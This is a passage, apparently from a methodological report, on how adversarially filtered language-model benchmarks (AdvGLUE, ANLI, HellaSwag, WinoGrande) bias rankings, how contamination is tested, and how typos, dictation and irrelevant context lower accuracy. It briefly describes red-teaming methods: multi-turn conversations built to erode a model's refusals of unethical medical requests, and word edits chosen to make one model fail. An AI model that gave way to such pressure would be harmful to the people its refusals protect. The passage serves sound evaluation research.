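Comparisons within *aiXamine* are more reliable, because every model was tested on the same items with the same settings. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B are too close to rank confidently, since each average has a margin of error of about three points. Both are clearly ahead of GPT-4o, mainly because of MNLI, where Gemini scored 86.8%, Gemma 79.3% and GPT-4o 50.4%.

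*aiXamine* mistakenly describes AdvGLUE as measuring performance in "clean conditions" and contrasts it with AdvGLUE++. AdvGLUE's items are adversarial too, so Gemini's drop from 85.4% on AdvGLUE to 68.9% on AdvGLUE++ is a difference between two adversarial sets. Many of the labels in AdvGLUE++ are also unchecked. *aiXamine* includes no ordinary GLUE items, so its results can't be used to measure how much accuracy any model loses under attack.

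AdvGLUE is not clearly saturated on these results. The five models' scores span 14 points, but the best is already within the 85% to 92% range that the AdvGLUE paper reported for people. Some of the remaining errors will come from faulty items, and the development set is too small to measure differences of a few points near the top.

### Testing for contamination

All three benchmarks have been public for at least five years, so a model might score high because its training data included some of their items. Researchers test for this in several ways, but each method can miss some cases.

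If a model's training data is available, software can search it for runs of words that also occur in the benchmark. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for runs of 13 tokens.

| | Premises found | Long hypotheses found |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 72% | 10 of 273 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 71% | 5 of 218 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 34% | 3 of 228 |
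| MNLI | 21% | 18 of 448 |

Almost every training set includes Wikipedia, the source of the passages in ANLI's first two rounds, but seeing a passage does not reveal the correct label for a hypothesis that someone later wrote about it. Finding the hypotheses themselves in training data would be better evidence of contamination. The search found few of them, though it would miss reworded copies.

Madaan and colleagues searched their own models' training data for eight-token runs shared with the benchmarks. They then calculated the estimated performance gain, which is accuracy on all items minus accuracy on the items that appear clean. They found almost no gain on the NLI benchmarks, except for a large one on ANLI at the strictest setting. At that setting, nearly every ANLI item contained some overlap, so hardly any clean items were left for comparison.

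Suppose a model scores 70% on 1,200 items and 60% on the only 50 that count as clean. The estimated gain is ten points, but the margin of error on those 50 items alone is almost 14 points. The researchers had good reason to treat the ANLI result as noise. They ran this test only on the two models they had trained, so the result isn't direct evidence about Llama 3.1 405B.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. At first it succeeded on 67.5% of items from ANLI's round 1, which looked like memorization. But the hidden word often appeared in the other half of the item, where the model could copy it. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 34.0%, not far from the 29.0% on MNLI.

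Min-K%++ measures the probability a model gives to the least likely tokens in a text, which should be higher if the model was trained on that text. For ANLI's first two rounds, the result was unusually high for OLMo 3 32B but not for Qwen3.8-27B. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute OLMo's result to the Wikipedia passages, which is consistent with the search of the training data.

Chizhov and colleagues measured how similar each HellaSwag validation item was to the closest item in the training split. Items on which a model gave the same answer with and without the context were no closer to the training split than the rest. This suggests that training on that split does not explain why the answers match. The comparison doesn't test whether a model has seen the validation items themselves, whose answers are also public.

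A hidden test set gives better protection than any of these checks, as long as the developer can't see the items. For public sets, the most convincing test is to write new items of the same kind after the model's training cutoff and compare the scores. A large drop on new items of equal difficulty would point to contamination. Equal difficulty is hard to achieve for an adversarial benchmark, because a new set filtered against a current model would be harder for reasons unrelated to memorization.

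## Comparing models on items chosen because one model failed them

Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 candidate items correctly. If a benchmark builder uses A as the adversary model and keeps only the 200 items that A got wrong, A scores 0%. B's score depends on how many of those 200 items it also got wrong.

| | Errors independent | Half of A's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 700 |
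| Only A right | 160 | 100 |
| Only B right | 160 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 100 |
| B's score on the 200 kept items | 80% | 50% |

A and B are equally accurate in both columns, and a reader can't tell that from either 80% or 50%. A fair comparison weighs the items that only A got right against those that only B got right, but the filter deletes all of the first group and keeps all of the second.

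Scores on the kept items can also rank other models in the wrong order. Model C answers 70% of the candidates correctly, and its errors are independent of A's, so it also scores 70% on the kept items. If B fails half of the items A failed, it scores 50%, which is 20 points below C, even though C is the weaker model. A model's score on the kept items is 1 minus the probability that it fails an item A has failed, so the score depends on both the model's ability and its similarity to A.

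Real models' errors overlap a good deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. For one model from Google and one from the company Writer, the rate was 99.87%, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often. This measure differs from the overlap in the table because it leaves out questions that only one model missed, but it still makes it unsafe to assume that models' errors are independent.

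### How AFLite filters a dataset

HellaSwag's filter needs a generator to supply new distractors. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, deletes whole items from an existing dataset instead. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WINOGRANDE*, introduced it for a common-sense test in which a model fills a blank with one of two people or things named in the sentence. Crowd workers wrote 77,000 questions, and about 53,000 passed a check by three other workers. The filter then ran as follows:

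1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and set those questions aside.
2. Use this RoBERTa to turn each of the other 47,000 questions into an embedding, and leave the embeddings fixed from then on.
3. Train a simple linear classifier on the embeddings of 10,000 random questions, and have it predict the answers to all the others. Do this 64 times.
4. Give each question a predictability score, the share of its predictions that were right.
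5. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, but none that scores below 0.75.
6. Return to step 3 with the questions that remain. Stop when a pass deletes fewer than 500 or when no more than 10,000 are left.

On the first pass each classifier trains on about a fifth of the questions, so each question gets about 50 predictions from classifiers that have not seen it. If 45 of the 50 are right, the question scores 0.9 and the filter can delete it, while a question with 30 right predictions scores 0.6 and stays. RoBERTa processes each question only once, whereas HellaSwag retrained BERT-Large on every pass.

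AFLite left 12,282 questions. It deleted one in which a monkey plays with the balls and ignores the blocks because "he found them exciting". The positive adjective goes with the thing the monkey likes, and a classifier can learn from thousands of such sentences to match positive words with positive words and negative with negative. It kept one in which Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, and the model has to work out who had less time to get ready for school.

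RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the finished test and people scored 94.0%. AFLite filtered the questions using linear classifiers on RoBERTa's embeddings, but a fully trained RoBERTa is much stronger than those classifiers and could still answer many of the questions that remained. It had also trained on about 41,000 questions, including some 31,000 that AFLite had filtered out.

RoBERTa did no better than guessing when Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it on only the 9,248 surviving training questions, but it reached 74.7% when trained on 10,234 questions drawn from the full training set. The small number of surviving questions therefore doesn't explain the failure, and training on the deleted questions must have helped RoBERTa answer the surviving ones. Either some shortcuts survived the filter, or the deleted questions contained useful information as well as shortcuts.

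### The case for filtering

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest defense of AFLite. Most methods for removing annotation artifacts start from a pattern a researcher has already noticed, such as negation in contradictions. AFLite searches the embeddings for anything that predicts the label, so it can remove artifacts that nobody has identified.

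"Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases" defines the representation bias R(Φ, S, M) of a dataset S as the average accuracy, on held-out items, of classifiers of type M trained on part of S using the embeddings Φ. The ideal filter would find the subset of at least n items with the lowest R. Trying every subset is infeasible, so AFLite approximates the answer by repeatedly deleting the most predictable items.

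To test this, they planted a clue in artificial data. The points lay in two rings, which a linear classifier can't separate, but 75% of the points also carried an extra feature that revealed which ring they were in. In the version with the widest gap between the rings, filtering with AFLite cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, close to guessing. The accuracy of a classifier able to learn the rings fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. With the narrowest gap, that classifier's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 70.7%, so the filter also removed some items that were easy for legitimate reasons.

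The experiment on real data compared RoBERTa models trained on all of SNLI, on the part left after filtering, and on a random part of the same size. The table gives accuracy on the HANS items where the hypothesis reuses words from the premise but does not follow from it.

| Training data | Items | Same words in another order | An unbroken run of words | A complete phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 550,000 | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
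| Random part | 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered part | 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

A model trained on the third of the data that AFLite selected did better than one trained on all of it. After further training on each ANLI round, the model that started from filtered data also led by 6.6 points in round 1, 0.8 in round 2 and 2.7 in round 3. On seven other categories of diagnostic items, though, its results ranged from 2.7 points worse than the full-data model's to 2.1 points better. The HANS comparison also leaves out the items where the hypothesis follows from the premise, so a model that had only become more likely to reject hypotheses would also score higher on it.

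These gains concern training data. The scores on SNLI after filtering with three different adversaries are more relevant to whether a filtered set is a fair test of models. Le Bras and colleagues filtered both the training and test items.

| | Original SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM+ELMo | 88.7% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
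| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa came first in every column, even on the set filtered with its own embeddings, so filtering doesn't always change a ranking. But filtering did change the size of RoBERTa's lead over BERT, which was 1.3 points on the original data, 9.6 after filtering with BERT and 5.6 after filtering with RoBERTa.

Filtering removed clues in the wording. The accuracy of a RoBERTa model that saw only the hypothesis fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. But human accuracy also fell by ten points, and Le Bras and colleagues concede that the filter may delete items that are simply easy. One deleted item pairs a description of a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand with the hypothesis that a man smiles. Any competent reader should get this right, and a test without such items can't detect a model that gets them wrong.

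### Eighteen adversaries and four datasets

Three models are too few to show how a filter affects rankings in general. Phang and colleagues used 18, ranging from small research models to the largest versions of DeBERTa. They used each model in turn as the adversary and evaluated all 18 on the resulting test. The datasets were MNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense (Cosmos QA and SocialIQA).

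The researchers changed AFLite so that it filtered only the test items. The linear classifiers trained on training items, and each pass deleted every test item above the predictability threshold. They fine-tuned each adversary to supply the embeddings, using a tenth of the training data, or 5,000 items for the common-sense tests. They fine-tuned the models being tested separately, on nearly all the training data. Each reported result averages several runs, so a single unlucky run can't explain the patterns.

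Scores fell for nearly every model as the adversary grew stronger, because stronger adversaries left harder items. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, a large DeBERTa. Chance is about 33%. On the common-sense tests, most models stayed well above chance. On three of the datasets, the weakest few models did slightly better as the adversaries grew stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that this is because weak models follow crude rules of thumb. On their account, filtering with a weak adversary keeps the items that break those rules, while a stronger adversary gets these items right and so removes them.

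The ranking of the models depended on the adversary. On MNLI and SNLI, strong adversaries scrambled the ranking. On the common-sense tests, the stronger models still tended to score higher, but their exact order varied.

Phang and colleagues offer two explanations. The more damaging one is that filtering may produce unreliable tests. The milder one is that it may leave items so hard that every model is close to guessing, so small chance differences decide the order. On MNLI and SNLI, the scores clustered between 35% and 45%. If 18 models are spread evenly over those ten points, neighbors are about 0.6 points apart. With 1,000 items left (a number chosen for illustration), each score would have a margin of error of about three points, so much of the order would be due to chance.

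Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank on the version filtered using the same pretrained model. Almost all models ranked lower on the filtered version, typically by several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. No model rose, whereas chance alone would also have lifted some from the middle of the list. This is the study's clearest evidence that a filter is unfair to a particular model. The researchers fine-tuned the adversary and the evaluated model separately, so sharing a pretrained base is enough to put a model at a disadvantage.

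**The kept items had lower annotator agreement.** MNLI and SNLI include labels from five people for each test item. Agreement was high on the items deleted in the first pass and fell among the kept items as adversaries became stronger. The study can't show whether those items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled, because filtering collects all three, but comparisons between models came to depend on the items that people disagreed about most.

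Items that people write against a model seem to behave similarly. Phang and colleagues trained the same models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on ANLI. In round 1, about half scored around chance and the stronger ones did clearly better. In rounds 2 and 3, most scored at chance, apart from the largest DeBERTa models, but RoBERTa-Large, the adversary, scored well below it. AdversarialQA, a question-answering set written against three models in turn, gave broadly similar results. Only two of the 18 models had served as adversaries in these collections, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion from these results. The study also left out text generators such as GPT-3, which work differently from most of the models it tested.

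### When several models vote

Newer benchmarks often filter questions with a panel of models, dropping any question that at least a set number of them answer correctly. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, examined how this affects the models on the panel.

Suppose a benchmark keeps a question only if fewer than two models in a panel of four answer it correctly. Model A's answer affects whether the question is kept only when exactly one of the other three is right. In that case, the question stays if A fails it and is removed if A answers it correctly, and both outcomes count against A.

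The next table uses invented numbers to compare A's score when A is on the panel with its score when an outside model replaces it. The panel always keeps the 100 questions that the other three models all failed. It keeps each of another 50 questions only if A or its replacement fails it.

| | A votes | Outside model votes instead |
|---|---|---|
| All three others wrong | 100 kept, A right on 30 | 100 kept, A right on 30 |
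| One of the others right | 30 kept, A right on 0 | 25 kept, A right on 10 |
| A's score | 30/130 = 23% | 40/125 = 32% |

Li proves that a model on the filtering panel can never score higher on the questions kept using its own vote than on those kept when an outside model replaces it, provided the same answers are used for voting and scoring. The proof does not cover new answers generated with a different prompt, but on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the penalty carried over to another prompt format. Giving half the panel's seats to one model family also put other models in that family at a small disadvantage, compared with a more varied panel.

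Li then examined MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU whose builders used a panel of models to remove easy questions. Model rankings changed more on the MMLU questions that remained than on random selections or selections of matched difficulty. The changes were concentrated among models scoring near chance and models derived from Llama 2, whose family accounted for half the panel's votes. Li could not establish that any panel model had swapped places with a model not derived from the panel. These results fit both of Phang and colleagues' findings, that rankings become unstable near chance and that models related to the adversary are at a disadvantage.

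The choice of questions can affect a comparison even without a filter. In earlier work that Li describes, researchers chose questions by features that predicted whether models descended from Llama or from Alibaba's Qwen would do better. The two families were nearly tied on two reasoning benchmarks, but selecting questions this way could put either one ahead by six to eleven points.

### Is failure a good reason to keep an item?

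Bowman and Dahl argue that choosing items because current models get them wrong is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a good benchmark.

They argue that it is not sufficient, first because any model that makes mistakes would score zero on a test of only those mistakes, however odd the items. Such a test also rewards new models for being different from the adversary instead of better, because it leaves out items that would expose a new model's own errors. A developer could exploit this by pretraining a new model only on text that the adversary was not trained on, so that the two would share fewer quirks.

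Filtering also removes most items that test skills the adversary has mastered. If the adversary handles negation well, few items on negation remain, and a later model that handles it badly loses very few points. Bowman and Dahl describe this as mode-seeking, meaning that the test concentrates on a few kinds of failure and stops covering the whole task.

They think it is unnecessary because a benchmark can be hard and informative in other ways. They ask that a benchmark cover the range of language the task involves, have reliable labels, contain enough items to detect real differences, and not favor models with harmful social biases. They suggest meeting these criteria with methods that don't need an adversary model, such as having experts fill gaps in crowdsourced data or paying writers a bonus for avoiding overused phrases.

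They acknowledge that their proposal is expensive. A few thousand items can detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. They estimate that 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, on optimistic assumptions. This is a practical argument for filtering, because an item that two models both get right doesn't help show which is better, and a filter removes many such items cheaply. But, as with A and B, it also removes the items that only the adversary gets right.

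Le Bras and colleagues also defend adversarial filtering on the grounds that ordinary benchmarks overstate what models can do, because common, repetitive items with artifacts crowd out the rarer ones. Bowman and Dahl accept much of that criticism but reject adversarial filtering as the solution. Kiela and colleagues expect faster progress from collecting data against current models over repeated rounds. In principle, this also weakens the incentive to build a model that merely differs from the adversary, since a model that reached the top that way could become the adversary in the next round. ANLI stopped after three rounds, so its test set lacks this protection.

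The scores of an adversary and of models built on the same pretrained base can't be compared with other models' scores on the items that adversary was used to select. The defenders are right that filtered items don't just reflect one model's quirks, because filtering with one model made the test harder for nearly all the others. It is less clear whether a filtered test ranks unrelated models correctly. Li's results are reassuring for models well above chance, but they come from one benchmark, and although they don't establish a reversal in the rankings, they don't rule one out. The gains from training on filtered data don't help answer this question, since data that is good for training can still be unfair to some models when used as a test.

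### Checking a benchmark for filtering bias

A filter can also favor the models used in it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built *JMedEthicBench*, a Japanese test of whether models refuse unethical medical requests. They started with 3,350 requests and kept the 1,935 that at least two of five models had refused. The five came from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Because the filter kept requests that some of these models had refused, the concern was that their families would look safer than they are.

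Other models then expanded the requests into longer conversations meant to gradually overcome a model's refusal, and Liu and colleagues scored the replies for safety from 1 to 10. They compared 15 models from the five families with three from outside them, Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2.

| | Models | Mean safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Outside models | 3 | 6.17 |
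| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |

Only Claude and GPT scored far above the outside models, and the difference between the 15 models from the filtering families and the three outsiders was not significant (p = 0.30). Liu and colleagues conclude that the families' scores reflect real differences in safety, but they caution, rightly, that three outside models are too few to rule out a filtering effect. A second calculation put the filtering families' average advantage between 0.03 and 2.11 points, which just excludes zero. Gemini's low score doesn't rule out that the filter helped it, because it might have scored even lower on requests chosen without any Gemini model.

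Li's method would be more direct: repeat the selection with an outside model in one family's seat, and see whether that family's score changes.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether models did better on conversations written by their own family. After adjusting for each model's average and each conversation's difficulty, they found that Claude models did 1.11 points worse on theirs, while Gemini and Qwen models showed no clear difference. *BenchBench* (2026), a study of tests that language models write, found that most families did slightly better on their own items in a set of computer science questions, while Claude and Qwen3 did worse. It warns that such a gap may only mean that one family writes harder items. Unlike a simple comparison of averages, the adjustment for difficulty in JMedEthicBench deals with that problem.

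### Edits that hurt one model more than others

Altering items can disadvantage one model as much as filtering them can. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) looked for small wording changes to 285 MMLU questions that would make one model fail while others still answered correctly. They mainly tested small open models.

Word substitutions aimed at Mistral-7B lowered its accuracy from 59% to 46%, while Qwen2-7B stayed at 74% and Llama-3.1-8B went from 69% to 71%. When the substitutions were aimed at Qwen2-7B, its accuracy fell from 74% to 58%, while that of the smaller Qwen2-1.5B rose from 58% to 62%. With 285 questions, each score has a margin of error of five or six points, so the smaller model's final lead may be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the loss of the larger model's 16-point lead. Some of the paper's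 other results are weaker because they cover only one subject, college chemistry.

These edits show how someone could deliberately change a ranking, since the search chose them for their one-sided effect. The same study also ran an ordinary attack on Qwen2-7B, without taking the other models into account. Qwen lost 22 points, while Mistral lost eight and Llama nine. A builder who attacks a single model and publishes the altered items therefore unintentionally puts that model at a disadvantage.

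AdvGLUE's transfer requirement gives some protection, but all three of its adversaries were BERT or RoBERTa models, so the requirement could not remove edits that fool only that family of models.

### Making the comparison fairer

Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of adversaries, so that the penalty doesn't fall on a single model. Choosing models from different companies is not a reliable way to get variety, since the Google and Writer models make nearly identical errors. A benchmark builder can measure variety by running possible adversaries on a sample of candidate items and counting how often each pair fails the same ones. Some overlap is inevitable because some items are hard for all models, so it is more useful to compare pairs of similar accuracy.

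The group should also include models as strong as those the benchmark will rank, because GPT-5.6 still found clues in the legal questions that Ovcharov had filtered with Claude Haiku 4.5. Other models could also use the clues that Haiku found. On a sample of the deleted questions, eleven of twelve models scored between 52% and 79% from the options alone. Using more adversaries also costs more, and Phang and colleagues point out that it would not fix low annotator agreement, which appeared with every adversary.

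Whatever the filter, a results table should name the models used as adversaries and leave them out of the ranking, along with any model built on the same pretrained base. For ANLI's second and third rounds, for example, the ranking should exclude RoBERTa and its descendants. If the adversaries included a model from every major family, few models would be left to rank. In that case, the benchmark's builder can publish each adversary's answer to every candidate item, including the rejected ones. Anyone comparing two models could then repeat the selection using only the answers of adversaries unrelated to either.

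Bowman and Dahl would accept a competition that treats all models alike. For each model, people try to write valid items that it fails, and the organizers compare how hard this is across models. Bowman and Dahl recommend running such competitions occasionally, alongside frequent tests on a conventional benchmark.

The simplest safeguard is to publish an unfiltered companion test set. When builders filter a pool of candidates, they can set aside a random sample of the deleted items for this purpose and check its labels as carefully as those of the kept items. Sakaguchi and colleagues released WinoGrande's deleted questions, but as training data, so those questions can't be used to test a model that has trained on them.

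With both scores, a tester can work out how a model would have done on the whole pool. If k is the share of candidates that the filter kept,

overall accuracy = k × (accuracy on kept items) + (1 − k) × (accuracy on deleted items).

In the example of A and B, k is 0.2. A scores 0% on the kept items and 100% on the deleted ones. If B shares half of A's errors, it scores 50% on the kept items and 87.5% (700 of 800) on the deleted ones.

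| | Kept items | Deleted items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0.2 × 0% + 0.8 × 100% = 80% |
| B | 50% | 87.5% | 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 87.5% = 80% |

The two models are tied again. The companion set need not be large. In a bigger pool with the same proportions, 300 deleted items would be enough to estimate B's 87.5% accuracy on such items to within about four points and its overall accuracy to within about three.

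## Judging reliability on faulty and hostile input

A developer can't estimate how often a model will fail in use from its AdvGLUE score alone. The estimate also requires knowing what users will send and, for hostile input, what attackers can do. Without that knowledge, a score of 80% doesn't establish that the model will mishandle a fifth of users' messages, or that it is robust enough to release.

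### From a score to a failure rate

Suppose users' inputs fall into a few types, such as clean messages, messages with typos and messages with irrelevant text attached. If qₖ is the share of inputs of type k and eₖ is the model's failure rate on that type, the failure rate in use is

Σₖ qₖeₖ.

A benchmark can at best provide the eₖ, because the qₖ depend on who uses the product. The next table uses invented numbers for two models and a benchmark in which half the items have typos and half have irrelevant text. In a phone app, 70% of messages are clean, 28% have typos and 2% have irrelevant text. In a document-search tool, 70% are clean, 2% have typos and 28% have irrelevant text.

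| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on clean messages | 2% | 2% |
| Failure rate on typos | 10% | 30% |
| Failure rate on irrelevant text | 30% | 10% |
| Benchmark score | 80% | 80% |
| Failure rate in the phone app | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| Failure rate in the document-search tool | 10.0% | 4.8% |

The two models tie on the benchmark, but in each product one fails about twice as often as the other. None of the four failure rates in the products is close to the 20% implied by the benchmark score.

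With an adversarially filtered benchmark, the eₖ are unknown too. Suppose users make 1,000 typos and a filter keeps only the 20 most damaging. A model that fails on 10 of those 20 and on none of the rest scores 50% on the filtered test but fails on only 1% of users' typos.

Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, but people type it one letter at a time, so a slip can change or break up a block. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) put five kinds of typing error into the 35,030 multiple-choice exam questions of the KMMLU benchmark. They also counted errors of the same kinds in a corpus of real Korean input errors. The accuracy figures below are for EXAONE-7.8B, a Korean-English model that scored 47.2% on the clean questions.

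| Kind of error | Share of real keyboard errors | Average drop in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 43.5% | 0.3 |
| Wrong letter | 39.5% | 3.5 |
| Missing last letter of a syllable | 19.6% | 3.9 |
| Repeated letter | 12.9% | 1.9 |
| Letters in the wrong order | 3.9% | 5.8 |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because one error can be of several kinds.)

The average drop is 3.1 points if each kind of error counts equally, but 2.3 if the kinds are weighted by their real frequency, because the most damaging kind is the rarest and the most common barely lowers scores. The weighted average still doesn't measure the failure rate in use, since the corpus gives each kind's share of the errors but not the share of questions that contain an error.

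### Typing errors

In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters on 500 requests to a voice assistant. The models had to choose which of 60 labels matched what the user wanted. In separate tests, the researchers added random typos, removed punctuation, swapped neighboring words and put everything in lowercase. They focused on the 28 models that got more than 30% of the unaltered requests right.

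Removing punctuation had little effect, and swapping words lowered scores by 2.2 points on average. Converting the requests to lowercase made no difference for any of the 28 models, which suggests that they were already in lowercase. Typos did the most damage, though the amount varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B lost 6.9 points and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost 25.9. The sharpest contrast was between two models of the same size from Alibaba's Qwen series.

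| | Clean requests | Requests with typos | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 60.1% | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 61.1% | 1.3 |

Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored highest of all the models on clean text, but it lost its nine-point lead over its successor when typos were added. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy does not predict robustness to typos. However, they used only one random set of typos and do not report a correlation across the 28 models. Their result shows that a model with high clean accuracy can be fragile, but it does not show that clean accuracy and robustness are unrelated.

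They also recommend Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for input with many typos. Its small drop in accuracy is a poor reason to choose it, because the accuracy itself matters more to users. If a share t of requests contain typos like those in the test, Qwen2-7B-Instruct's accuracy is 71.8 − 11.7t and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's is 62.4 − 1.3t. These are equal when t is about 0.9, so Qwen2-7B-Instruct gives more right answers unless at least about nine in ten requests contain such typos.

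#### Where larger models do better

Small errors in French questions reduced larger models' performance less than smaller models'. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) altered 4,200 questions from seven tasks, including a French version of HellaSwag. They removed apostrophes or accents, or added typos based on the French keyboard, and made a mild and a stronger version of each question. The stronger version changed about 5% of the words for apostrophes and 10% for accents and typos. Language models checked all the altered questions, and three people reviewed a random 5% of them and any that one of the checking models had failed.

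The stronger version lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.8 points and Qwen3-32B's by only 0.7. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the loss fell from 1.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model to 0.6 for the 27-billion-parameter one. These losses are small, and only those of the two smaller Qwen models were statistically significant.

Size did not protect the models' probability estimates as consistently. Yu and colleagues measured these with the Brier score, which grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the right answer. The score rose by 0.013 for Qwen3-32B and by 0.009 for Qwen3-14B. A product that hands uncertain cases to a person depends on these probabilities, so its developer should test them in addition to accuracy.

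Lee and Lee found that larger model size did not protect against errors in Korean text. When letters were in the wrong order, EXAONE-7.8B lost 5.8 points and the 2.4-billion-parameter version lost 3.5. The larger model was still more accurate on the faulty questions, at 41.4% compared with 38.4%. The French and Korean results are hard to compare because the Korean tests altered up to a quarter of the syllables.

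### Speech and dictation

Many people now dictate to language models, and dictated text can differ from typed text in more than spelling. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) compared typed and dictated input on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using up to 200 questions from each of six benchmarks in arithmetic, programming and multiple choice. They simulated keyboard slips with fixed rules. Instead of recording speech, they had a language model rewrite the questions to resemble transcribed speech or text tidied up by dictation software.

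On average, the models lost 3.0% of their clean accuracy with keyboard slips and 9.7% with the speech versions. They lost by far the most, 24.1%, when a rewrite shortened the question. Shortening can remove facts that the model needs, so some of these questions no longer had the same answer. When Hu and colleagues counted only the questions that a language-model judge classified as unchanged, the loss fell to 14.9%.

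Speech lowered scores by 6 to 7 points more than typing did when the models had to work out and write an answer, but by no more than typing did on multiple-choice questions. In HellaSwag, ANLI and AdvGLUE, a model always chooses from fixed answers, so its scores may understate how much faulty input harms performance on longer tasks.

Hu and colleagues also scored identical clean questions twice, and 7.5% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse because of small variations in how the computer did the calculations. Without this control, a tester counting changed answers would blame such changes on the typos.

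#### Does reasoning help?

Hu and colleagues tested one model, Qwen3-8B, on 164 arithmetic questions, both with and without reasoning. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong letters | 7.3 | No measurable drop |
| Neighboring key pressed | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Conversational speech | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Shortened question | 27.0 | 33.5 |

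This pattern makes sense, since a model can work out a misspelled word from its context but cannot recover a missing fact. Lee and Lee's Korean results are less encouraging. Asking four models to reason step by step raised accuracy on both faulty and clean questions, but for three of them, the gap between clean questions and those with letters in the wrong order grew. With A.X-3.1-Light, a Korean model, the gap grew from 3.3 to 5.0 points, so reasoning improved its accuracy without making it more robust to these errors.

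### Irrelevant context

A model may also receive a clean question along with unrelated text, such as a badly chosen search result. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) created the NoisyBench benchmark in *Lost in the Noise* by adding such text to questions from 11 datasets covering document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They used random documents, unrelated chat histories and misleading passages written by a language model to resemble the question. They removed additions that might help a model answer. They tested seven models from 2025, three of which are in the table.

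| Average score | Question alone | Random document | Unrelated chat | Misleading passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Gemini scored highest on clean questions, but gpt-oss-120b scored slightly higher with misleading passages, so clean accuracy again did not predict which model would be most accurate on misleading input.

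Lee and colleagues report that state-of-the-art models' scores fall by up to 80%. The 80% figure is for the small DeepSeek model, and it is that large because they used the harmonic mean, which a single score near zero pulls down sharply. This model's score on one tool-use task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, its overall score falls from 48.5 to 26.8, or by 45%, and Gemini's falls from 80.2 to 57.0, or by 29%. The two falls are almost the same in points, at 21.7 and 23.2.

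The effect also depends on the task. Misleading passages cut Gemini's score from 87.3 to 37.4 on questions that combine facts from several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. NoisyBench does not measure how often real searches return such passages, so estimating failure rates from these figures would require more data.

Lee and colleagues also tested models as agents that could use tools such as search and a calculator over several steps. The agents did better than the same models without tools on clean questions, but worse when any of the three kinds of text was added. Lee and colleagues think agents trust what their tools return and carry early mistakes into later steps. A developer who tests only the underlying model could miss failures that appear once the model has tools.

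### The same knowledge in another form

Users can also ask about the same thing in different ways. In *HellaSwag-Pro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) made seven variants of each of 1,600 questions in English and Chinese. In one original question, a lady walks to a barbell, bends down and grabs the pole. The right ending is that she stands and lifts the weight over her head.

| Variant | What changes in the example |
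|---|---|
| Problem restatement | The words: a woman approaches a weightlifting bar |
| Reverse conversion | The model sees her lift the weight and chooses what came before |
| Causal inference | The model chooses why she lifted it |
| Sentence ordering | The model puts three shuffled sentences in order |
| Scenario refinement | She changes her mind, so another ending becomes correct |
| Negative transformation | The model chooses what she will not do |
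| Critical testing | She postpones her workout, so none of the endings fits |

The researchers tested 41 models from 2024 or earlier. The last column below is calculated from their other figures.

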